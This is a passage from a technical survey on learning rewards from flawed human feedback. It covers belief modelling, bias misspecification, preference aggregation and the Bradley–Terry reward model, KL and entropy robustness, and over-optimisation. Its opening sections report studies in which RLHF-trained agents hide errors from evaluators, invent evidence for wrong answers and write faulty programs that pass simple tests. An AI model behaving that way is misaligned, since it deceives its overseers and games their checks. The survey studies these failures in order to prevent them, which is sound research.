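| Install and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

A moderately suspicious evaluator's feedback trains the agent to hide errors, even though showing them is better. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent stops hiding errors once the evaluator's suspicion exceeds 5/6, and in simulations its behaviour switched exactly at the predicted point.

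But suspicion can also lead the agent to a worse policy. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the best policy is to stop after the driver. An evaluator with a suspicion of 0.9 suspects that stopping hides a failure and scores it −4.4, but scores an open attempt −2.5. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to avoid looking dishonest. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning the agent gives up real reward to correct the evaluator's unfairly low opinion of it.

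They prove that whenever RLHF picks the wrong policy in this way, at least one of the two problems is present. The chosen policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so its apparent value minus its true value must be larger than the best policy's. That difference can be larger only if the evaluator overestimates the chosen policy more or underestimates it less. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation, and it also covers DPO.

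An evaluator who knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly would avoid this problem. They would know when an agent that tends to hide errors had hidden one, and would lower its rating. But training changes the policy while the evaluator's beliefs about it stay the same.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found a similar effect with real people. Their evaluators could see everything but didn't have time to check it. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs, although these were hardly more likely to be correct. For questions about passages, training with a task-specific reward model raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted from 41% to 65%. The rate for incorrect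 programs rose by 18 points.

The models learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests. For programming, the researchers rewarded passing the two simplest tests instead of using direct human feedback, because they had noticed that people relied on a few simple tests. The experiment used ordinary training methods and is good evidence that optimising for limited checks can make errors harder to catch. The models were small, with 7 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in current systems.

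### Modelling what the evaluator believed

Lang and colleagues propose to put the evaluator's beliefs into the model. If B(ξ|o) is the probability that the evaluator assigns to trajectory ξ after observing o, the learner fits a reward function r with

P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β[Σ B(ξ|o) r(ξ) − Σ B(ξ|o′) r(ξ)])

A high score for an empty log then counts as approval of what the evaluator thinks happened, not of what did happen.

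The researchers tested this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF chose a bad policy. The learner knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly and found the best policy in three of them, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the case from the table with a suspicion of 0.5. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the feedback determines only a weighted average of the rewards for the two possibilities. If the evaluator thinks both equally likely, rewards of 11 and 11 fit the feedback perfectly, but so do 1 for success with errors shown and 21 for success with errors suppressed. More feedback on the same logs can't rule out the second pair, which would teach the agent to hide errors.

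If the beliefs leave no ambiguity about the reward, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the learned reward. Otherwise, a reward that fits the feedback can lead to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF does.

Nobody could list an evaluator's beliefs about every possible trajectory of a real system. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) instead assume that evaluators think in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security flaw. The feedback is the sum of the rewards for the features the evaluator believes are present. If the evaluator never notices a security flaw, their feedback is compatible with any reward for flaws, including a positive one.

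If the learner knows which flaws the evaluator noticed, it can use one noticed flaw to correct the score of a program whose flaw was missed. Suppose a valid program is worth 2 and a flaw lowers its value by 5. The evaluator sees two flawed programs, misses the flaw in the first and scores it 2, then notices the flaw in the second and scores it −3. A learner that knows this can subtract one score from the other to find the penalty of 5, and correct the first score to −3. A learner that assumes the evaluator noticed both flaws will average the apparent penalties, 0 and 5, and estimate the penalty at only 2.5.

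Lang and Forré prove that the learner can interpret the feedback correctly without an exact model of the evaluator. A broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of true rewards and feedback that the correct model allows, and if the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the rewards within that broader model. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI, and imitating the evaluator's blind spots by prompting the AI to think like a typical evaluator or by using an earlier, less capable version of it. They have not tested the proposal, and they call the imitation of blind spots its most speculative part. It is uncertain whether telling an AI to think like a person also changes its internal representations.

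Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that hand-specified belief models don't carry over to open-ended tasks. They instead train a second model to detect deception from the agent's whole trajectory.

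## When errors are systematic or people disagree

A learner that receives every signal correctly can still go wrong if people's errors follow a pattern. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between a reward one step away, worth 1, and a reward five steps away, worth 2. Waiting carries no penalty, but this person is short-sighted, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value to them by 0.7. They therefore value the near reward at 0.70 and the far one at 0.34. With β = 2, they pick the near reward 67% of the time.

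The learner is given β and the value of the near reward, and must estimate the far one's. If it models the person's choices as merely noisy, it infers that the far reward is worth less than the near one, since noisy people pick the better option more often than the worse one. The table gives its estimates when near choices make up the expected share of the data.

| Choices observed | Estimated value of the far reward | 95% range |
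|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.64 | −0.03 to 1.30 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.70 |

The true value of 2 lies outside every range, and more data makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. Changing β doesn't help, because only a negative value, about −0.73, would produce the right estimate.

### Biases that hide the reward and biases that reveal it

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulated people in *Human irrationality* because researchers can't assign biases to real people or look up their true rewards. They created the biases by altering one part of the Bellman equation at a time. Some simulated people had the optimism or extremal bias that Ghosal and colleagues later tested, while others misjudged how random the world was or gave extra weight to losses. Two kinds were short-sighted, either discounting the future heavily or planning only a few steps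 ahead. The learner was given up to 30 steps of behaviour in each of 20 small random environments and calculated exact probabilities for 64 candidate rewards.

When the learner assumed that a biased person was noisy-rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. Suppose the learner in the example starts with even odds that the far reward is worth 2 or 0.5, then sees seven near choices and three far ones. Under the noisy-rational model, the odds become about 9,300 to 1 against the true value, and the learner's log loss rises from 0.69 to 9.1.

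The results were very different when the learner knew the bias exactly. For every type of bias except distorted weighing of gains and losses, there was at least one strength at which the learner could infer more about the reward from 30 steps of biased behaviour than from 30 steps of perfectly rational behaviour. Optimism helped most. Many other settings made inference harder, especially extreme ones.

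A bias helps a learner infer the reward if it makes behaviour depend more on the reward. In one gridworld, a rational person always walks around a hole to reach a reward worth 4, whether a smaller reward nearby is worth 0 or 1. A short-sighted person heads for the smaller reward only if it is worth 1, so the learner can infer its value from their route. Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four candidate rewards. When the simulated driver planned three steps ahead, the learner typically gave the true reward a probability of 0.50. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the probability was 0.25, no better than guessing, because drivers with different rewards merged in much the same way.

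The learner needs a precise model of a bias to benefit from it, but even a rough model can be much better than treating the bias as noise. Suppose the learner in the opening example knows that the person discounts later rewards, but not by how much.

| Value kept per step of delay, as assumed by the learner | Estimated value of the far reward |
|---|---|
| 100% (no discounting) | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.91 |
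| 80% | 1.33 |
| 70% (correct) | 2.00 |
| 60% | 3.04 |

Assuming 80% or 60% gives the correct ranking of the two rewards, even though neither is the true value, but assuming 90% still gives the wrong ranking. In the simulations, assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength often worked better than assuming people were noisily rational. So did mistaking heavy discounting for a short planning horizon, or the reverse. However, each simulated person had only one bias, and real people have several at once.

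### How much error the model can tolerate

No model of a person is exact, so it matters whether a small modelling error causes only a small error in the learned reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging theorem about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure modelling error by the KL divergence from the person's real choice probabilities to the model's, and reward error by the squared distance between the true and learned reward parameters.

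The discouraging theorem applies to continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any dataset, any model and any tolerance ε, however small, there is a possible person whose choices stay within ε of the model in every state and under every reward, yet the squared reward error for that person is more than half of the largest possible value.

The proof builds this person from the learner's own model. At each action in the dataset, it adds a tall spike of probability density, but only under one reward, which is far from the one the learner will infer. The spikes are narrow enough to hold almost no probability, so the KL divergence stays tiny. Under that reward, the recorded actions are exactly the ones with the highest density. The learner's model has no spikes, so the learner infers a different reward from the same actions.

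Hong and colleagues consider such a person unrealistic, since no natural bias singles out exactly the actions that someone happened to record. The person would also rarely produce this dataset, because the spikes hold so little probability. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for every dataset, but it doesn't show that large errors are common.

The encouraging theorem is about the average over datasets. If θ* is the true reward parameter and θ̂ the learned one, then

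E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(person‖model)]

where the expectation on the right is over the states the person visits, with both sets of choice probabilities calculated at the true reward. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. For every action a and state s, the log-probability must curve downwards as the reward parameters change, at a rate of at least c:

ln π(a|s; θ′) ≤ ln π(a|s; θ) + (slope at θ)·(θ′ − θ) − (c/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

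This gives the likelihood a single, reasonably sharp peak. With unlimited data, the proof of the bound is short. The learner's average log loss is lowest at θ̂, and the curvature makes it at least (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ*‖² higher at θ*. The loss at θ* equals the entropy of the person's choices plus the KL divergence. No model can have a loss below that entropy, so the loss at θ* exceeds the loss at θ̂ by at most the KL divergence. Combining the two inequalities gives the bound. Hong and colleagues assume log-concavity for both the person and the model, but this proof needs it only for the model.

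In the opening example, let the unknown parameter be the near reward minus the far one, with a known range of −1 to 1. With β = 2, c is 0.42 and 2/c is about 4.8. For a mildly short-sighted person, who keeps 95% of a reward's value per step, the KL divergence is 0.050. The bound on the squared error is 0.24, and the actual squared error is 0.16. For the person who keeps 70%, the divergence is 0.84 and the bound is 4.02. Two numbers between −1 and 1 can't have a squared difference above 4, so the bound adds no information for a bias this strong.

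Log-concavity fails if an action becomes less attractive and then more attractive again as a reward rises. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which moving up is best when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Seeing someone move up is evidence for both ranges, and a small change in behaviour can shift the best fit from one to the other. The condition also fails if changing the parameters doesn't affect behaviour. Adding a constant to every reward leaves noisy-rational choices unchanged, which makes c zero unless the learner fixes that constant in advance.

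Hong and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that only one reward fits best. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that this assumption is false in most real problems. They also criticise squared distance as a measure of reward error. If a reward function gives one option 0.01 and the rest zero, changing the 0.01 to −0.01 is a tiny change by this measure but reverses the person's preference, while changing it to 100 is a huge change but keeps the ranking the same.

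Hong and colleagues' experiments support their optimism within limits. In three gridworlds, the learner had to infer how much a goal was worth from simulated people who could also stop at a nearer spot worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time, and the simulated people either underestimated this risk or were short-sighted. In both cases, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence. The pattern was the same in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, where the learner had to infer the landing pad's position from simulated players who misjudged the engines or were still learning the game.

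Ten real people then played Lunar Lander, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The reward error fell as the researchers gradually shifted the learner's model of the human from near-perfect play towards the imitation policy. But the imitation policy also stood in for the true human, so the model was bound to do well by the end. Every experiment also had only one unknown number, so few wrong rewards could fit the behaviour.

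The experiments matter because the general bounds can be very loose. Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence when the only error is in the discount factor, the share of a reward's value that remains after one step. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500 nats.

### Which departures from noisy rationality are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask whether a reward learned from unlimited data would meet either of two standards, rather than measuring distances. The weaker standard requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

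| What the learner assumes | When the best policies come out right | When the whole ranking comes out right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Only if the assumption is exactly right | No guarantee, even if the assumption is right |
| Noisy rationality | If the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | If the only error is in β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | If the only error is in the weight on entropy |

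The noisy-rational model is therefore fairly robust if only the best policy matters. Suppose someone picks options worth 1, 0.5 and 0 with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. These errors don't follow the exponential formula, and a learner that assumes β = 2 estimates rewards of 1, 0.20 and 0.89. It identifies the best option but reverses the order of the other two, so it would choose the wrong one if the best were unavailable. With the short-sighted person, the learner wouldn't identify even the best option, because that person chooses the worse reward more often than the better one.

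Except in trivial cases, none of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong assumptions about how actions change the world. The discount factor is the more surprising problem, since researchers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily. The problem arises from potential shaping, which adds γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, where γ₁ is a discount factor and Φ(s) is a number assigned to s. A learner that assumes γ₁ can't distinguish the shaped reward from the original. If the true factor is γ₂, the additions no longer cancel, and each later visit to a state s adds a bonus of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s) before discounting. For example, if γ₁ is 0.99, γ₂ is 0.98 and Φ(s) is 1,000, the bonus is 10.

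A wrong world model has a similar effect. If the learner believes an action succeeds half the time, it can't distinguish rewards of 10 for success and −10 for failure from rewards of zero for both, because each pair averages zero. If the true chance of success is 60%, the first pair averages 2 and the second still averages zero.

Skalse and Abate presumed in 2022 that small errors of this kind would do little harm. But Φ can be arbitrarily large, so even a tiny error in the discount factor can matter unless the learner has some reason to avoid large rewards. In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate use a distance based on how rewards rank policies and conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large reward errors. Their results probably differ from those of Hong and colleagues largely because the range of rewards under consideration is different. A learner that has to find one number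 is much harder to mislead than one that allows any reward for any transition.

### Can behaviour separate wants from irrationality?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we can't solve these problems by learning people's biases along with their rewards from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For any reward and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

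Three absurd explanations therefore fit everyone:

- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed set of rules.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and succeeds perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and fails perfectly.

Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because each explanation would also fit whatever they do next. This makes the problem worse than the ambiguity about speeding on ice, which could be resolved by watching a few winter drives.

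Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the three absurd ones contain almost nothing else, so they are among the shortest. A realistic account of someone's wants and biases is longer. Reversing both the wants and the planner in that account adds only a few characters, so choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out that people want the opposite of what they seem to want. The negative β from earlier is a special case of this reversal. The argument is partly informal, since program length depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make any explanation short.

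Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, and that it can't get these assumptions from observation. They also point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that humans already share such assumptions.

The best reply is that the theorem holds, but once the learner has assumed the form of the bias, ordinary data can determine its strength and the reward together. Every row of the discounting table above fits the short-sighted person's choices equally well. Suppose the learner assumes only that the person discounts at a constant rate, with β and the near reward known as before. It can then move the far reward to three steps away and observe more choices. The rows now give different probabilities that the person picks the near reward: 51% if they keep 70% of a reward's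 value per step and the far reward is worth 2, 56% if they keep 80% and it is worth 1.33, and 67% if they don't discount and it is worth 0.64.

Skalse and Abate also note that if the true reward probably belongs to a restricted set, and the learner searches only that set, the model needs to be robust only within it. For example, if a single transition carries all the reward, a wrong discount factor no longer changes which policy is best. Calibration tasks with known rewards also rely on an assumption, namely that a person's biases carry over from one task to another. These assumptions are modest, but they can be wrong. Someone who discounts the first minute of waiting heavily and later minutes lightly would break the constant-rate assumption, and the learner would again attribute part of the bias to the reward.

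### Disagreement treated as noise

The same confusion arises when people make no mistakes but want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the feedback but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they followed.

Suppose a population contains two groups who value three responses differently. Each person compares every pair equally often and always picks the response they value more.

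| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of people | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to the other 40% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average value | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Average share of comparisons won | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Fitted Bradley–Terry reward | 0 | 0.31 | −1.24 |

A beats both B and C by 60% to 40% and has by far the highest average value, but the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first because everyone prefers B to C. The fit predicts that 58% of people will prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

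This follows from the way the loss works. At its minimum, the slope for each response i is zero, which means that

Σⱼ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ

where pᵢⱼ is the share of people who prefer i to j. If we count a comparison of a response with itself as a tie, the left side is the same increasing function of rᵢ for every response. A response with a higher average share of wins therefore always gets a higher reward. Ranking options by this average is a voting rule called the Borda count, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. The result also follows the logic of maximum entropy. As Fang and colleagues noted, the Bradley–Terry model is the most spread-out model with given average scores, so those averages are all it keeps from the data.

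It is less clear whether B is the wrong choice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that the Borda count favours responses with broad support over divisive ones. Nobody ranks B last, while 40% of people rank A last. The comparisons also don't show how strongly the majority prefers A. If the first group valued A at 1.1 instead of 10, every comparison would come out the same, but A's average value would be 0.66 and B would have the highest average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons with hidden context, however many comparisons it receives.

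Disagreement behaves like noise when the hidden influences on each response are independent and have the same well-behaved distribution. The fitted ranking then matches the average values. This condition fails when a group cares much more about one kind of response. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so training makes the chatbot omit this information, even for the minority who need it most.

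The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If just over a third of the majority group falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average share of wins would drop below 0.60 and A would come first.

### Learning a spread of values

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that predict a distribution of values for each response instead of a single score. In one version, response a has a mean μₐ and a standard deviation sₐ, and

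P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b)/√(sₐ² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, people prefer the better response 92% of the time. If both are 2, the figure is 64%. The spread thus acts like a separate rationality coefficient for each pair, except that it stands for disagreement instead of carelessness. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible values.

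The researchers tested both versions on HH-RLHF, whose annotators judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. When the data is combined, the reward model has no information about which standard applied. The first version attributed 53% of the variation in value to the responses themselves in the combined data, compared with 89% in the helpfulness data alone and 77% in the harmlessness data alone. The drop correctly indicates that something is missing from the combined data.

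They then gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The cautious versions in the table score each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution, which penalises responses that some annotators would strongly dislike.

| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Matches people's helpfulness judgements |
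|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The benefit came from the caution, because both distributional models did worse than the standard one when they used average values. The researchers tested only how the reward models scored existing responses, so the results don't show how a chatbot trained with those reward models would behave. The formula also treats the values of the two responses as independent, although the same annotator judges both. In the three-response example, the people who value A least value B most, a connection the model can't represent.

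### What voting theory adds

The Borda count is an old voting rule, and its known faults carry over to reward models. Halpern and colleagues focus on near-duplicates, which are common when a language model generates the responses. Suppose the three-response example also includes three paraphrases of A, and people are evenly split among A's four wordings. Each wording now wins 54% of its comparisons on average and B wins 52%, so A moves into first place although nobody's opinion has changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives a response less weight if it has close neighbours, much as LESS does for trajectories. If the four wordings share the weight of one response, B returns to first place. Like LESS, the correction needs someone to decide what counts as similar.

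A reward model can even contradict a unanimous vote, because real models calculate rewards from features that responses share. This couldn't happen if each response had its own adjustable reward. If length were the only feature and longer answers won most comparisons, the model would rank a rambling answer above its concise version even if every annotator preferred the concise one. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a broad family of losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, can fail this way when rewards are a weighted sum of features.

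Other rules handle the three responses differently. Developers often keep only the majority's preference for each pair before training, which would put A first because majorities prefer it to both B and C. Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use a reward. It looks for a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time against those of any other policy. In the example, that policy always gives response A. If majorities instead preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, it would give each of the three some of the time.

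Halpern and colleagues compare these rules by how much average value they can lose in the worst case, assuming people follow the noisy-rational model and value responses between 0 and 1. They measure this loss as the ratio of the best possible average value to the average value a rule achieves. For Bradley–Terry training without a KL penalty, the worst-case ratio grows at least in proportion to β and at most as β². For Nash learning it grows as β/2, the best any rule can do with one anonymous comparison per person. The loss grows with β because more reliable people, like more skilled demonstrators, reveal less about how much better one option is.

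Asking each person more than one question can help more than changing the rule. With only one comparison per person, developers can't tell whether a population is indifferent between two responses or divided into two groups with strong opposing preferences, since both split evenly. Two comparisons per person are enough to separate the groups under fairly mild conditions. Developers can then train a reward model for each group, or a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed shares. In the example, two rewards with weights of 60% and 40% reproduce every comparison exactly.

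### Language models with several orderings

Replacing human annotators with a language model doesn't guarantee a single set of preferences. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to choose one item from every pair in sets of 50. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life.

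Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. If its choices came from one ordering with independent noise, it would pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule far more than noise could explain for nearly every combination of model and task, even when the researchers kept the prompt and the order of the options fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete.

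Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, each with its own ordering and share of random answers. In most cases, the mixture predicted comparisons of unseen pairs at least as well as a single ordering did, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and the half-lives. On the car dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of almost five orderings, while Gemma 4 31B needed only one. Human answers to the same dilemmas split into three groups. The largest, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, protected doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's ordering resembled that of the largest group and left out that of the 26% group, so a developer who used the model as a judge would probably get consistent labels that omit a substantial minority's view.

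The study tested models on forced choices rather than as judges in a training pipeline, and the researchers acknowledge that noise shared between comparisons could be mistaken for extra orderings. Multiple orderings also don't always reflect multiple sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed about three orderings for the populations of American cities, a question with a single right answer. Two of them ranked Denver third and the dominant one ranked it 41st out of 50, though it is the 19th largest city in the country.

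## Optimising a policy against a reward learned from flawed feedback

Errors in feedback become errors in the learned reward, and training a policy on that reward amplifies their effect. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward model overrates them.

Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 equally good responses, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The top score will typically be about 3.24 above the mean, all of it error. If the true values also vary, independently and with a standard deviation of 1, the top score will be about 4.58 above the mean, and only half of that is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal values and errors. The real share of an above-average score is

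variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

With errors like these, a higher score still indicates a better response on average, so stronger selection wastes effort but doesn't make the outcome worse. The outcome can get worse when training moves the policy towards responses unlike any in the comparison data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will then produce answers far longer than any the annotators saw.

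Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound how much an error can grow in this way. Let e be the reward model's root-mean-square error on responses from the reference policy, which supplied its training data. For a given prompt, the average error under a new policy π is at most

e × √(Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y))

where the sum runs over all responses y. In the earlier example, training changed the probabilities of three options from 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.34, 0.38 and 0.28, which gives a factor of 1.34. A policy that always chose the first option would have a factor of 3.2. If it always chose a response to which the reference policy gave a one-in-a-million chance, the factor would be 1,000.

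### Entropy as protection against a wrong reward

Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning rewards a policy for spreading its choices. It maximises the expected total of

r(s, a) + τ H(π(·|s))

over the steps of a task, where H is the entropy of the policy's choice in state s. For n actions this is the KL-penalised objective with a uniform reference policy, apart from a constant.

Researchers had long suspected that such policies tolerate errors in the reward. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved a version of this for τ = 1. Their theorem equates the objective with the lowest total reward the policy could receive if an opponent replaced r with any r̃ that satisfies

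E[Σₜ ln Σₐ exp(r(sₜ, a) − r̃(sₜ, a))] ≤ ε

where the expectation is over the states the policy visits, and ε is the opponent's error budget.

For a single step with n actions, we can find the worst reward directly. Let Δ(a) = r(a) − r̃(a) be the amount by which r overrates action a. The opponent wants to make Σ π(a)Δ(a) as large as possible while keeping ln Σ exp(Δ(a)) at or below ε. Define q(a) = exp(Δ(a))/Σ exp(Δ), which is a probability distribution. Then

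Σ π(a)Δ(a) = Σ π(a) ln q(a) + ln Σ exp(Δ(a)) ≤ −H(π) + ε

because Σ π ln q is largest when q = π. The opponent reaches this limit with Δ(a) = ln π(a) + ε, so the worst reward is

r̃(a) = r(a) − ln π(a) − ε

and its average under the policy is E[r] + H(π) − ε.

Eysenbach and Levine's proof omits the final −ε. This doesn't change which policy is best, but it affects what the guarantee covers. In the one-step case, the worst-case average reward equals the entropy-regularised objective only when ε = 0. The set then contains only rewards that are higher than r for every action, so the guarantee doesn't protect against overrated responses. The original reward r has Δ = 0 for every action, so it belongs to the set only if ε is at least ln n. With ε = ln n, the worst-case average reward is E[r] − KL(π‖uniform).

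The table uses this budget for options worth 1, 0.5 and 0. It compares the best entropy-regularised policy with one that nearly always picks the first option.

| Reward r | Spread-out policy | Worst reward for that policy | Confident policy | Worst reward for that policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.98 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 4.01 |
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 3.51 |
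| Average received | 0.66 under r | 0.58 | 0.985 under r | 0.00 |

The opponent's best move against the spread-out policy is to make the rewards of all three options equal. The confident policy earns more if r is right, but an opponent can reduce its average reward to zero by lowering the reward of the option it nearly always picks from 1 to −0.08, even while greatly raising the rewards of the other two.

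Even with ε = ln n, the set excludes some ordinary errors. If r overrates the first of three options by 0.5 and is right about the other two, the set includes that error only if the budget is at least 1.29, but ln 3 is about 1.10. With a budget of ln 3, r can overrate one option only if it underrates another. Raising the budget to 1.29 would cover the 0.5 error but lower the guaranteed average from 0.58 to 0.39.

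In longer tasks, the set also depends on the policy, because the budget is an average over the states the policy visits. If a robot seldom enters a workshop, the learned reward there can be badly wrong without using much of the budget. The same error may exceed the budget if the robot works there all day. Developers therefore can't say in advance which errors the method will tolerate, and the true reward can fall outside the set when training changes where the robot goes.

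Eysenbach and Levine also describe a smaller set that applies the same budget in every state and doesn't depend on the policy. This set is more useful because repeating the one-step calculation in each state gives the same worst-case total. But it requires the learned reward to be roughly right everywhere, even in states where nobody has given feedback.

Their experiments are stronger evidence of robustness to physical changes than to wrong rewards. In a task where a robot had to insert a peg, they searched for the most harmful way to move the hole. Ordinary and entropy-regularised policies both coped with small shifts, but only the entropy-regularised one still succeeded at 1.5 or 2 centimetres. To test robustness to reward errors, they evaluated policies on r − ln π in four simulated control tasks, and the entropy-regularised policies did better. This was to be expected, because the average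 of r − ln π is reward plus entropy, which those policies had trained to maximise with a smaller weight on entropy.

### What the KL penalty guarantees

The same derivation works for a general reference policy and any τ. The KL-penalised objective E[r] − τ KL(π‖π_ref) is the worst-case average over all rewards r̃ with

Σ π_ref(a) exp((r(a) − r̃(a))/τ) ≤ 1

and the worst reward is r − τ ln(π/π_ref). The learned reward now always belongs to the set. A response with reference probability q can be overrated by at most τ ln(1/q), which is 1.38 for a one-in-a-million response when τ = 0.1.

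We can turn this into a bound on the true reward. If X is the error in the learned reward, meaning the learned reward minus the true one, then for any positive τ

average true reward ≥ average learned reward − τ KL(π‖π_ref) − τ ln E_ref[exp(X/τ)]

where E_ref is an average over the reference policy's responses. For normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation s, the last term is s²/(2τ). Choosing the τ that gives the tightest bound shows that the learned reward overstates the true one by at most s√(2 KL). If s = 1 and the policy has moved 2 nats, the overstatement is at most 2. This guarantee doesn't require anyone to know which responses the reward model overrates, which is the best argument for the penalty.

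### How over-optimisation was first measured

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when training optimises a policy too far against a learned reward. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of annotators. They generated 100,000 comparisons, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred, and used them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

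They used two methods of optimisation. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, which moves the policy by ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. The other method was reinforcement learning. With d = √KL as the distance from the starting policy, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. With both methods, the gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at a score of 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

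Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their scores fell more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. With the same reward model, policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters scored highest at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not over-optimise sooner.

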